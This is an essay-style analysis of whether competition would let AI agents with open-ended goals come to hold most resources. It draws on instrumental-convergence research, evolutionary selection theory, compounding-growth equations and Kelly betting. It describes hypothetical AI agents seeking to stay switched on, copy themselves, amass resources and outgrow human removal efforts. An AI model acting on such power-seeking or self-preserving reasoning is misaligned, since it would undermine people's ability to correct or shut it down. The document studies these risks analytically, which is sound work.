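# Would competition favor AI agents with open-ended goals?

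## What is the argument that competition would favor AI agents with open-ended goals?

The hypothesis that competition favors open-ended goals concerns a world in which many AI agents pursue different aims at the same time. An AI agent here is a system that has goals in the outside world and does whatever it believes will best achieve them. Many such agents consist of a language model inside a larger program. A person states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the program carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in. Most such objectives are modest, but if the hypothesis is right, the few agents that never stop acquiring money, computing power and influence would come to hold most of all three.

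The argument combines two lines of research that developed separately. AI safety researchers have studied the reasons a single agent has for seeking power, and evolutionary biologists have studied what happens to a population whose members grow or multiply at different rates.

### Why an agent would seek power, and why it might not

Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. If a passer-by switches the robot off, the coffee never arrives, so the robot has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. Tarsney (2025) takes this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. A charged battery and some cash would also help with the errand. Instrumental pressure is the reason an agent has to seek resources, survival and influence because they help with its goal, whatever that goal is.

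The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, made the same point about a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, money for chess books and tutors, and copies of itself in scattered places, since losing any one copy would then matter less. A simple version of this behavior has already appeared in an experiment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, describes AI agents that played hide-and-seek and earned points only for hiding or finding, not for controlling objects. The hiders still learned to grab movable blocks and lock them into barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barriers.

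A robot that only has to make one cup of coffee has a bounded goal, meaning that a limited amount of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. A robot that tries to play chess as well as possible is never finished, because it can always use more computing power to play a little better. Its goal is open-ended, meaning that more resources always serve it better.

The bounded-goal objection is that most of what people want from AI agents is limited, such as a booked flight or a fixed bug. An agent with that kind of goal gains almost nothing from a second data center, and trying to seize one would take effort and invite retaliation. Such an agent still faces some instrumental pressure, but it is weak. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if developers cannot make AI systems robustly safe, they might still lower the risk by building systems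 whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what such a system gets by cooperating and what it could get by successful aggression.

The objection applies only to goals that can be fully satisfied, and a bounded utility function doesn't guarantee this, since an agent can keep making ever smaller improvements below the ceiling. In Tarsney's formal model, every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and most agents that maximize expected value are still tempted by near-absolute power. He finds that they are less tempted if their prospects without power are already very good or if seeking power would require large sacrifices. An agent whose task is nearly finished and takes few resources meets the first condition. He adds that in a world of many strong parties, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power, the general usefulness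 of power may be of fairly little help in predicting what agents will do.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different doubt that also applies to open-ended goals. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents with several values do not sacrifice all the others to the most useful one.

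Both doubts are about typical agents, and both seem to me-too general arguments about power to be strong ones.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "Both doubts are about typical agents, and against general claims about power both are strong."]

### The reply from selection

Someone who expects selection can grant all of this. Suppose that developers take Shulman's advice nearly everywhere, and that ninety-nine agents in a hundred have bounded goals and decent scruples. The argument then runs:

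1. Some agents have open-ended goals.
2. Those agents gain resources, or copies of themselves, faster than agents with bounded goals do.
3. Their copies and successors inherit the trait.
4. Nothing removes them as fast as they gain.

Therefore, agents with open-ended goals come to hold most resources.

Premise 1 is much weaker than the claim Thorstad attacks. His target is a claim about what a wide range of agents would do, whereas Premise 1 requires only a handful of agents with open-ended goals, which one careless developer or one ambitious customer could supply.

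The argument depends more on premise 2. The reasoning is that a bounded agent stops acquiring resources once it has met its goal, while an agent with an open-ended goal has a reason to reinvest its gains. But the premise is about how agents behave, and an agent's behavior may not match its goals. An expansionist agent, whether human-run or AI, is one that keeps turning its gains into more resources, copies or influence, whatever its final goal. Thorstad's bank example illustrates that an agent could have an open-ended goal and still decline to expand by most of the available means.

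Premise 3 is about lineages. A lineage is an agent together with its copies and the successors that inherit its traits. Software can be copied exactly, which supports the premise. But if a developer trains the next model from scratch with different methods, that model may not belong to the lineage at all.

Premise 4 holds as long as the removal rate stays below the growth gap. The growth gap is the growth rate of expansionist agents minus that of bounded agents. The removal rate is the rate at which people or rivals shut expansionist agents down, redesign them or replace them with bounded ones.

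If the conclusion is true, instrumental pressure returns in two ways. The first is replacement, in which no agent changes its goals but expansionists make up a growing share of the economy. Eventually the bounded agents, including Shulman's easily satisfied systems, survive but make up very little of it.

The second route is defense. A hospital's scheduling agent might need only a fixed amount of computing power, which is enough as long as nobody threatens its supply. If a large rival could outbid the hospital or break into its systems, the agent also needs cash reserves, allies, security or other means of protecting that supply, and it needs more of them as the rival grows. Tarsney observes that an "easy to please" agent, one that finds most outcomes close to ideal, will particularly want the power to protect itself against the few terrible ones. The scheduling agent is in this position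 when it faces an expansionist rival.

Defense can begin long before expansionists hold a majority, since one threatening neighbor is enough, and it doesn't require traits to be inherited. It should also stop if the neighbor disappears or if courts reliably protect property. Replacement is slower to start and harder to undo. Defense can also prevent replacement, because bounded agents that arm themselves have to grow, and if they grow as fast as the expansionists, premise 2 fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed this possibility in a talk.

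### What selection requires

Selection is the process by which some variants in a population persist or multiply more than others because of their traits. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behavior.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
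- **Heredity:** parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin restated them in 1985, in a passage reproduced in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. In this version, heredity means that offspring resemble their parents in the trait itself. This wording suits the AI case better because the trait is an open-ended goal. Premise 1 supplies the variation, premise 3 the heredity, and premises 2 and 4 together the difference in fitness. Lewontin did not need to separate growth from removal, but the separation is useful for AI agents because people can decide to raise the removal rate.

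The conditions don't require genes or scarcity. Lewontin stressed that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, selection still favors the one that divides faster. While the broth lasts, the slower strain's numbers don't fall, but its share of the population does. Similarly, expansionist agents could come to hold most resources in a booming economy without taking anything from anyone, and the bounded agents would be affected only when something they need ran short.

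Fitness depends on the environment, sometimes completely. Lewontin reports experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage. An AI agent's drive to grow might likewise give it a large advantage in one market and none in another.

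Another of his examples closely resembles the contrast between bounded and expansionist agents. When the body repairs a wound, certain cells multiply faster, then slow down again once the wound has healed. In a tumor, the feedback that would slow them has failed, and the cells keep dividing until they crowd out their neighbors. Radiation and chemotherapy work by lowering the relative fitness of dividing cells, which in effect targets premise 4.

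Meeting the three conditions does not determine which traits will spread. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine?* against Dan Hendrycks, who argued that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions and will therefore favor selfish systems. They regard the conditions as a minimal test, which the breeding of docile farm animals also passes. They also rightly separate the argument from selection and the argument from instrumental pressure. Instrumental pressure works through an agent's reasoning about its goal, while selection can favor a trait even in things that do not reason, such as bacteria.

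### What competes, and how to count the winners

In AI, selection could act on models, prompts, deployed agents or firms. Biologists faced a similar confusion over genes, organisms and groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains the terms philosophers developed to resolve it. A replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication". An interactor is an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment, so that its success or failure determines which replicators spread. In a herd of deer, a swift deer is an interactor and its genes are replicators.

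A model's weights, the numbers set during training, fit the role of replicator. So does a prompt, the written instructions that steer a model, because people copy prompts word for word. The deployed agent, with its model, prompt, tools and accounts, is an interactor because it wins or loses contracts. A firm is an interactor on a larger scale, though it cannot copy itself very exactly.

These distinctions affect where to look for open-ended goals. Suppose ten thousand agents run on one model and differ only in their prompts. If the agents told to keep growing the account bring in more business, people will copy those instructions, and open-ended goals will spread through the population while the model stays the same. A developer who tested only the model would miss this change. Only some prompts are copied, though. An instruction saved in a popular template may be copied indefinitely, while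 one that someone types once and discards is not. Biologists make a similar distinction between the DNA in a chicken's egg, which may be copied through endless generations, and the DNA in its wing, which is not passed on.

Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* that suppresses the normal particle inside a cell. Cells containing only the mutant die, so the two kinds persist together. Similarly, an AI agent that takes budget from the other agents in its company might spread inside the company and ruin it. Lewontin thought this opposition was strong enough to explain why some mixtures last. He calculated that a type of pollen with an advantage of 2.7 to 1 would cut the rival gene's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed it. He concluded that selection of this kind should be hard to find in nature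 unless another force holds it back.

Biologists usually measure success by number of offspring, but the argument's conclusion is about resources, and a lineage can have many offspring and few resources, or the reverse. A customer-service agent might run in ten million copies and own nothing, because its principals (the people or organizations it acts for) keep all the proceeds. A single trading agent might direct billions of dollars. Measured by resources, the trading agent would be more successful, despite having fewer copies.

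Growth without copying fits Lewontin's scheme only loosely. Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction. A firm that reinvests its profits for fifty years is a similar case. For such a firm, premise 3 requires its policy to last from year to year, through new managers, owners and AI models. Boudry and Friederich also note that developers borrow improvements from one another. The more they borrow, the more the lines of descent mix and the less strongly selection acts on any one lineage.

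### From Butler to Bostrom

Speculation of this kind began four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler proposed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped plants and animals, and he imagined the pocket watch driving the clock to extinction. He thought machines would eventually hold supremacy over the world, and people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

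The machines in Butler's letter have no open-ended goals. He pictured them as free of wants and ambition, spreading only because people find it in their own interest to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if this was impossible, human servitude to machines had already begun.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a modern form in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He considered a future population that could include digital minds able to copy themselves. Some members would spend part of their resources on things valuable in themselves, such as art, humor, play and friendship. Others would devote everything to surviving and multiplying. Bostrom argued that under free competition the second group might displace the first, even though hardly anyone would want that. He thought that lasting control over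 the process would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Bostrom's division differs slightly from the one between bounded and open-ended goals. An agent that wants unlimited art may still fall behind, because it spends resources on art that a rival reinvests. This kind of competition rewards reinvestment, so open-ended goals matter to the extent that they lead agents to reinvest, and an impatient agent with such goals may not.

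### What would have to be true

The premises fail in different ways, and different evidence bears on each.

- **Premise 1** is the easiest to grant. What remains open is whether the goals have to belong to AI agents at all, since a firm or a person with an open-ended goal could direct any number of bounded agents toward it.
- **Premise 2** depends on whether aggressive growth survives bad luck, and on whether markets in fact reward firms and investors that put growth first. It also fails if bounded agents can copy whatever the expansionists do. Experiments that put AI agents under selection test this premise together with premise 3.
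- **Premise 3** depends largely on the people who build, buy and deploy agents. If they choose restrained agents to copy, the trait that successors inherit will be restraint.
- **Premise 4** depends on those same choices, on whether others join forces against an agent that visibly expands, and on whether antitrust law, licensing and limits on capital can stop it.

Even if the premises are true, expansionists might grow only slightly faster than other agents and take so long to become a majority that the result would hardly matter to anyone now deciding how to build agents. Their advantage could also shrink as they become more common, which could leave both kinds of agent in place permanently.

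## How quickly could a few fast-growing agents come to hold most resources?

Suppose that expansionist agents hold 1% of all resources and grow 8 percentage points a year faster than bounded agents. They would hold half after about 57 years and 99% after about 115. If they grew 30 points faster, they would reach half in about 15 years. These figures assume that the growth gap never changes and that nobody removes any expansionists. Both assumptions are unreliable, and the figures are sensitive to changes in either.

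### The share equation

If expansionist resources grow at a steady, continuously compounded rate, then after t years they equal their starting value times e^(growth rate × t). The same holds for bounded agents at their own rate. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives:

odds after t years = starting odds × e^(d × t)

Here d is the growth gap, and the odds are the ratio of expansionist to bounded resources. When the expansionist share rises from 1% to 50%, the odds rise from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. This takes ln(99)/d years, or about 4.6/d, which is 57 years if d is 0.08 and 15 years if d is 0.30. Rising from 50% to 99% takes just as long, because it multiplies the odds by 99 again.

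Expansionists would take over a stagnant economy as fast as a booming one if the growth gap were the same in both. The starting share matters less than one might expect. If expansionists began with 0.01% instead of 1%, they would need 115 years to reach half at the 8-point gap, about as long as if they began with 1% and the gap were halved.

Gaps of this size occur among AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its *Data Insights* series that Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling. That is a gap of ln(4/3), or about 29 points. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025. By the share equation, they outgrew everyone else by about 21 points a year. But all of these firms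 and most of their competitors are trying to grow, so these figures don't show how much faster expansionists grow than agents that stop. Less than two years of data also can't establish that such a gap would last for fifteen years.

### Why equal skill is not enough

An agent's growth rate is its return multiplied by the fraction of that return it reinvests. If two equally skilled agents each earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests a fifth, the first grows at 10% a year and the second at 2%.

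An agent that stops at a target falls behind faster still. Suppose two equally good trading agents start with $1 million each and earn 10% a year, and one of them has the goal of reaching $2 million. Both get there in about seven years. The bounded agent then pays all its earnings to its principal and stays at $2 million, while the other keeps compounding and has about $148 million after fifty years. (The principal might of course reinvest the payments, in which case the bounded agent is working for an expansionist.)

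Economists have studied the same mechanism in human wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell discusses Thomas Piketty's observation that the rich tend both to save more and to earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, larger American university endowments tended to earn higher returns. Trammell argues that once almost all income comes from investments, people who consistently save the most will pull further and further ahead, even if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers.

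Historical data give this some support. Lieberknecht and Vermeulen (2022), in *Wealth and income inequality in the long run*, found that the top shares of wealth and income moved together over the past century in France and the United States. They explain this with a model in which the key quantity is how much the rich save relative to the average.

However, people do not always save the same fraction of their income, and *Is Piketty's second law of capitalism fundamental?* criticizes Piketty for assuming that they do. In the textbook growth model and in the theory of optimal saving, net saving falls to zero as growth does, and both theories fit American data reasonably well. An AI agent that kept reinvesting everything as its opportunities ran out would behave unlike most human savers, so human data are a poor guide to how much it would accumulate.

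An agent can also borrow to invest more than it earns. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Borrowing speeds up growth as long as returns exceed the interest, but it makes ruin more likely.

### What removal changes

Without removal, the share equation implies that the expansionists' share x changes at the rate d·x(1 − x). The factor (1 − x) slows the climb near the top, since expansionists who already hold nearly everything have few others to outgrow. Now suppose that each year people take a fraction m of expansionist resources, the removal rate, and put it in the hands of bounded agents. The share then changes at the rate:

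d·x(1 − x) − m·x

The expansionists' share, x, stops changing when d(1 − x) = m, which gives x = 1 − m/d, where d is the growth gap and m is the removal rate. If m is at least as large as d, removal outpaces growth at every share, and the expansionists' share falls toward zero. With a growth gap of 0.08 and a removal rate of 0.02, their share settles at 75%, and they take about 83 years to grow from 1% to half.

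| Removal rate | Average time before removal | Final share, gap of 8 points | Final share, gap of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 75% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 25 years | 50% | 87% |
| 0.06 | 17 years | 25% | 80% |
| 0.08 | 12.5 years | 0% | 73% |
| 0.30 | 3.3 years | 0% | 0% |

Weak removal achieves little. To hold expansionists at a tenth of all resources, people would have to remove them at nine-tenths of the growth gap, and a slightly higher rate would eliminate them. Starting early also takes much less effort. At a removal rate of 0.08, people have to seize 0.08% of the world's resources each year when expansionists hold 1%, but 4% when they hold half. By then the expansionists can also afford lawyers and lobbyists, so the removal rate m may fall as their share x rises.

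The share at which expansionists settle depends on where the confiscated resources go. If people destroy them, the bounded agents gain nothing, and the expansionists' odds keep growing at the rate d − m. With a gap of 0.08 and a removal rate of 0.02, expansionists would reach half in about 77 years and then continue toward 100%. If a court instead auctions a failed expansionist's data centers and another expansionist buys them, the removal doesn't change the expansionists' share.

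Removing some agents might also make the survivors grow faster. *Uneven Growth* (2022) models an economy in which random shocks wipe out fortunes at a rate p. In the long run, the return on wealth exceeds the rate at which people discount the future by an amount proportional to p, so more frequent shocks mean higher returns for the remaining fortunes. If AI agents compete for a similar pool of investments, shutting some down could leave better opportunities for the rest, and a removal rate that looked sufficient beforehand might prove too low.

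### Whether the gap would last

The growth gap shrinks when returns fall, even if expansionists still reinvest everything. Suppose the gap starts at 8 percentage points a year and halves every ten years. Expansionists who begin with 1% of resources would then never get past about 3%. If the gap halved every forty years, they would level off at about 50%. Exponential takeover therefore requires decades of good returns as well as a desire to grow.

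For most of history, the return on capital has fallen as capital accumulated. Trammell gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, while wages rise. He cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labor in the United States. He expects advanced robotics and AI to end this pattern, because robots that can do all the work stay useful as they multiply. If he is right, the share equation describes a fully automated economy much better than the present one.

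Growth also tends to slow as a company gets bigger, but recent AI companies don't fit this pattern neatly. Epoch AI found that after reaching $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic grew tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. It warned that such rates often fall with scale, and noted that Anthropic had already slowed to sevenfold. Then, in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Size alone had not caused a lasting slowdown by that point, though one may still come.

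The gap could even widen as agents grow. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies in which AI turns output into more labor, which produces more output, so growth keeps accelerating. In the simplest version, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts twice as large as another, with the larger initially growing at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%, the larger is six times the size of the smaller after 40 years and 51 times after 49 years. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at two.

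This kind of acceleration doesn't help a small minority, though. If the other economies trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, and *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. Expansionists with 1% of resources would face the same obstacle unless the bounded majority had stopped growing. The article also treats copying by rivals as a serious objection and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that copying may dwindle once AI systems do the research, since no human employee would then know the secrets.

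Forethought also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. Forethought adds in a later note that faster doubling is more plausible if AI systems first make rapid progress in improving their own software.

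### When growth has to come at others' expense

If an economy's total resources grow at rate G and expansionists' holdings grow at a faster rate g, expansionists can gain share without shrinking everyone else's combined holdings only until their share reaches G/g. The faster expansionists grow relative to the total, the sooner they reach that point.

A few companies could hold most of the world's AI computing power within a few years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI imagines that Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of it and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They would double their share in 2.5 years and hold about 80% within five. Everyone else's computing power would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only about 1.3-fold in the fifth, and by the end of that year it would be shrinking. Soon afterwards, the two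 companies could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

The supply of AI computing power is hard to speed up. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require more than doubling the industry's capital spending each year. This spending is already almost 1% of gross world product, so after seven doublings it would exceed today's gross world product.

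Hardware also limits how many agents can run at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. A lineage of 10,000 frontier agents that doubled every month would reach 171 million in about fourteen months. After that, each additional copy would have to displace another agent.

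Electricity supply is much less tight globally. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 and growth at 3.6% in 2026. Data centers therefore used about 1.7% of the total. If both growth rates held, other users would not have to cut back for around twenty years, by which time data centers would use a little over a fifth of the world's electricity.

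The agency expects data centers to use only about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the agency's forecast that world demand will grow by roughly 1,100 terawatt-hours every year until then. On these figures, data centers would account for about a twelfth of the increase, and the rest would go to homes, vehicles and industry.

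However, global totals can hide local shortages. The agency says new data centers can raise electricity prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare capacity. It expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips to last through at least the end of 2027. Growing demand also raises prices for others well before anyone's holdings shrink. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

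### Whether a smaller share harms bounded agents

A hospital's scheduling agent whose computing power is secure can do its job as well with a millionth of the world's resources as with a hundredth. A fixed task may even become cheaper to perform over time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, which far outweighs a 30% rise in the rental price of chips.

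Not everything gets cheaper, though. Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If a bounded agent's principal wants to spend a week there every summer but doesn't already own the beach, richer bidders could legally outbid the agent. A bounded agent is therefore safer holding what its goal requires than holding money to buy it later.

Protection against attack is harder to secure with fixed holdings. Suppose defense is so much easier than offense that a bounded agent can hold off a rival a thousand times its size. If the two start out equal, the rival exceeds that size in 86 years with a growth gap of 8 percentage points, or in 23 years with a gap of 30. Making defense ten times more effective adds only 29 years in the first case and 8 in the second. Better defensive technology can therefore delay the danger for a long time, but unless it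 keeps improving, bounded agents eventually have to grow or rely on someone else for protection.

Estimates of how much this lowers the value of the future are guesses. In a discussion of a talk by Carlsmith about "locust-like" value systems, which are focused only on growth and consumption, one commenter guessed that leaving them entirely unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The commenter thought defense would probably beat offense in space, but wanted serious safeguards in case it didn't.

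A rival that could defeat a bounded agent might still not attack it. If the rival were a thousand times larger, seizing everything the agent owns would add only 0.1% to the rival's resources, so even a modest expected penalty could make the attack unprofitable, as long as someone is still strong enough to impose one.

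## Does growing as aggressively as possible survive bad luck?

The share equation assumes steady growth, but an agent that grows by trading, lending or building data centers ahead of demand takes risks. If it stakes most of what it owns each time, a few losses in a row can ruin it, meaning that it cannot recover. Premise 2 would then be doubtful, because the most aggressive agents would keep eliminating themselves.

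The mathematics supports only part of this worry. Reckless bettors do lose to prudent ones in the long run, but a prudent bettor can still seek to expand. A lineage with many copies can also take risks that would ruin a single agent.

### Why reinvested wealth follows the logarithm

An agent that gains 50% and then loses 50% has 75% of what it started with, because each bet multiplies the wealth reinvested from the last one. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Here, ln(1.5) + ln(0.5) = 0.405 − 0.693 = −0.288, which is ln(0.75). Over many independent bets, the average of these logarithms settles near its expected value, so the long-run growth rate of reinvested wealth is the expected logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies it.

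Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, applied this to a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can still bet at even money. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time and the gambler stakes a fraction f of all his money on each. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so his growth rate is:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

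The slope of this curve is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2, so staking 20% gives the fastest growth, about 2% a bet. For an even-money bet won with probability q, the best stake is 2q − 1, so a gambler with no edge should stake nothing. The Kelly criterion is the general rule of staking whatever fraction gives the highest long-run growth rate.

Growth slows as the stake rises above 20%, and stops at about 39%. If gamblers stake more than that, their wealth shrinks toward zero, even though every bet is in their favor.

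| Stake | Growth of the mean per bet | Typical growth per bet | Mean after 100 bets (start = 1) | Median after 100 bets (start = 1) | Chance of being ahead after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 94% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 50.5 | 7.5 | 82% |
| 39% | 7.8% | 0% | 1,830 | 0.99 | 46% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | 13,800 | 0.03 | 24% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | 83 million | 0 | almost 0% |

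The rule depends on reinvestment. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payoff, because a loss this week doesn't reduce next week's stake. A bounded agent that works with a fixed allowance and pays out its earnings is in the same position, whereas an expansionist agent reinvests its earnings, so its losses compound.

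### Mean wealth and typical wealth

At a 50% stake, each bet adds 10% on average, and after 100 bets the mean is about 13,800 times the starting wealth. But a typical bettor wins 60 bets and loses 40, which leaves 1.5^60 × 0.5^40, or about 3% of the start. The mean is so high because a few bettors are extremely lucky. About half of it comes from the roughly two in a million who win at least 82 of their 100 bets.

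Most aggressive agents fail, but the richest agents at any given moment may well be aggressive ones. Suppose a thousand agents stake 20% of their wealth on each bet and another thousand stake 50%, each on its own series of 100 bets. The luckiest agent in each group will probably win about 75 times. With that record, the 20% staker ends up with about 3,300 times its starting wealth and the 50% staker with about 480,000 times. The agents staking 50% would very probably hold most of the two groups' combined money, with nearly all of their share belonging to a few agents.

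This doesn't last. After 1,000 bets, the luckiest of the thousand reckless agents would trail the luckiest prudent one by a factor of more than a hundred million. With only a thousand agents, none would be lucky enough to offset that many bad bets. Whether selection favors recklessness therefore depends on how many bets agents make before someone decides which to copy.

Even bettors who stake the Kelly amount can lose almost everything. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with a 14% edge. Starting from $1,000, Kelly bettors finished with a mean of $48,135 and a median of $17,269, but the unluckiest had $18 left. Bettors who staked half as much finished ahead in 95% of runs, compared with 87% for full Kelly. However, only one of them multiplied its money at least a hundredfold, compared with 166 Kelly bettors.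 In a second set of 2,000 runs, one Kelly bettor finished with about $319 million, which was 30% of all the money in those runs.

If money is infinitely divisible, a Kelly bettor never reaches zero, but in practice an agent's principal may shut it down long before it gets close. In the 60% example, a Kelly bettor has a 40% to 50% chance of losing half its starting money at some point. Staking 10% instead reduces this chance to around 10% and lowers the growth rate by only a quarter. If principals shut down every agent that fell to half its previous peak, they would eventually shut down every agent that kept staking a fixed fraction, but they would shut down those making large bets much sooner.

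The Kelly criterion also assumes that the bettor knows the odds. An agent that believes it wins 70% of its bets when it really wins 60% will stake 40% of its wealth on each bet and do slightly worse than an agent that never bets. An expansionist therefore needs both skill and an accurate estimate of it to grow at close to the maximum rate.

### What growth-optimal betting guarantees, and for whom

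The strongest general results in favor of the Kelly criterion come from Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961). Breiman compared a Kelly bettor with bettors who face the same outcomes but use another strategy, which may change over time. If the other strategy doesn't become close to Kelly's, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the other bettor's almost surely grows without limit. Also, no other strategy can beat the Kelly bettor's expected time to reach a wealth target by more than a fixed amount, however large the target. Algoet and Cover's *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) extended the long-run result to markets with any pattern of returns, provided that the investor uses all the information available at each step.

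The Kelly bettor's advantage can take many bets to show. A bettor who stakes 30% instead of 20% on the same coin has a 31% chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor after 100 bets, and about a 5% chance after 1,000.

Breiman also assumes odds that are fixed in advance, but large investors move prices. *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) builds on work by Blume and Easley and finds a similar result in a market where the investors' own bets set the prices. An investor who divides wealth among assets according to their expected payoffs eventually owns everything, unless the strategy comes to resemble holding the whole market. However, every investor in the model reinvests everything, so it leaves out bounded agents that stop reinvesting.

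In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011, first published in 1971), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer, but denied that this makes Kelly betting the right choice for everyone. The right choice depends on how much the bettor values different amounts of wealth, and Kelly betting is exactly right only for someone who values wealth in proportion to its logarithm. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, a reprint of his 1979 paper), Samuelson again conceded that the Kelly bettor will beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

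The 60% coin gives an idea of how much these tastes matter:

- **An agent that values every dollar equally** stakes everything each time. It has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten bets.
- **An agent that values the square root of its wealth** stakes 38% and typically grows by only 0.1% a bet.
- **An agent that values the logarithm of its wealth** stakes 20% and grows by 2%.
- **An agent whose utility is −1/wealth** stakes 10% and grows by 1.5%.

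The first three agents have open-ended goals, but two of them grow more slowly than the fourth, whose utility has a ceiling. An open-ended goal is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent will grow. Despite its ceiling, the fourth agent never stops growing, unlike an agent whose goal can be fully met. Samuelson found that when a utility function has a ceiling and is finite at zero wealth, no fixed betting fraction is best, and the best strategy is usually riskier than Kelly's when the agent is poor and safer when it is rich. An agent with a goal it can fully meet might therefore gamble quite hard while it is far short of its target, before it stops.

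Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, worked out what such agents do over long horizons. An investor with a constant attitude to proportional risks bets like a Kelly bettor with distorted beliefs about the odds. The square-root agent, for example, bets as if the coin came up in its favor 69% of the time. It may know the coin's true odds, but it cares so much about large, unlikely gains that it accepts a strategy that will almost surely disappoint it.

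Samuelson's objection is correct as advice to investors, but it barely weakens the argument from selection, which is about who ends up with the money, whether or not they chose wisely. The objection does make the argument's prediction more specific. Over a long series of bets, selection favors agents that behave as if they valued the logarithm of wealth, whatever they actually value.

### Many copies, many bets

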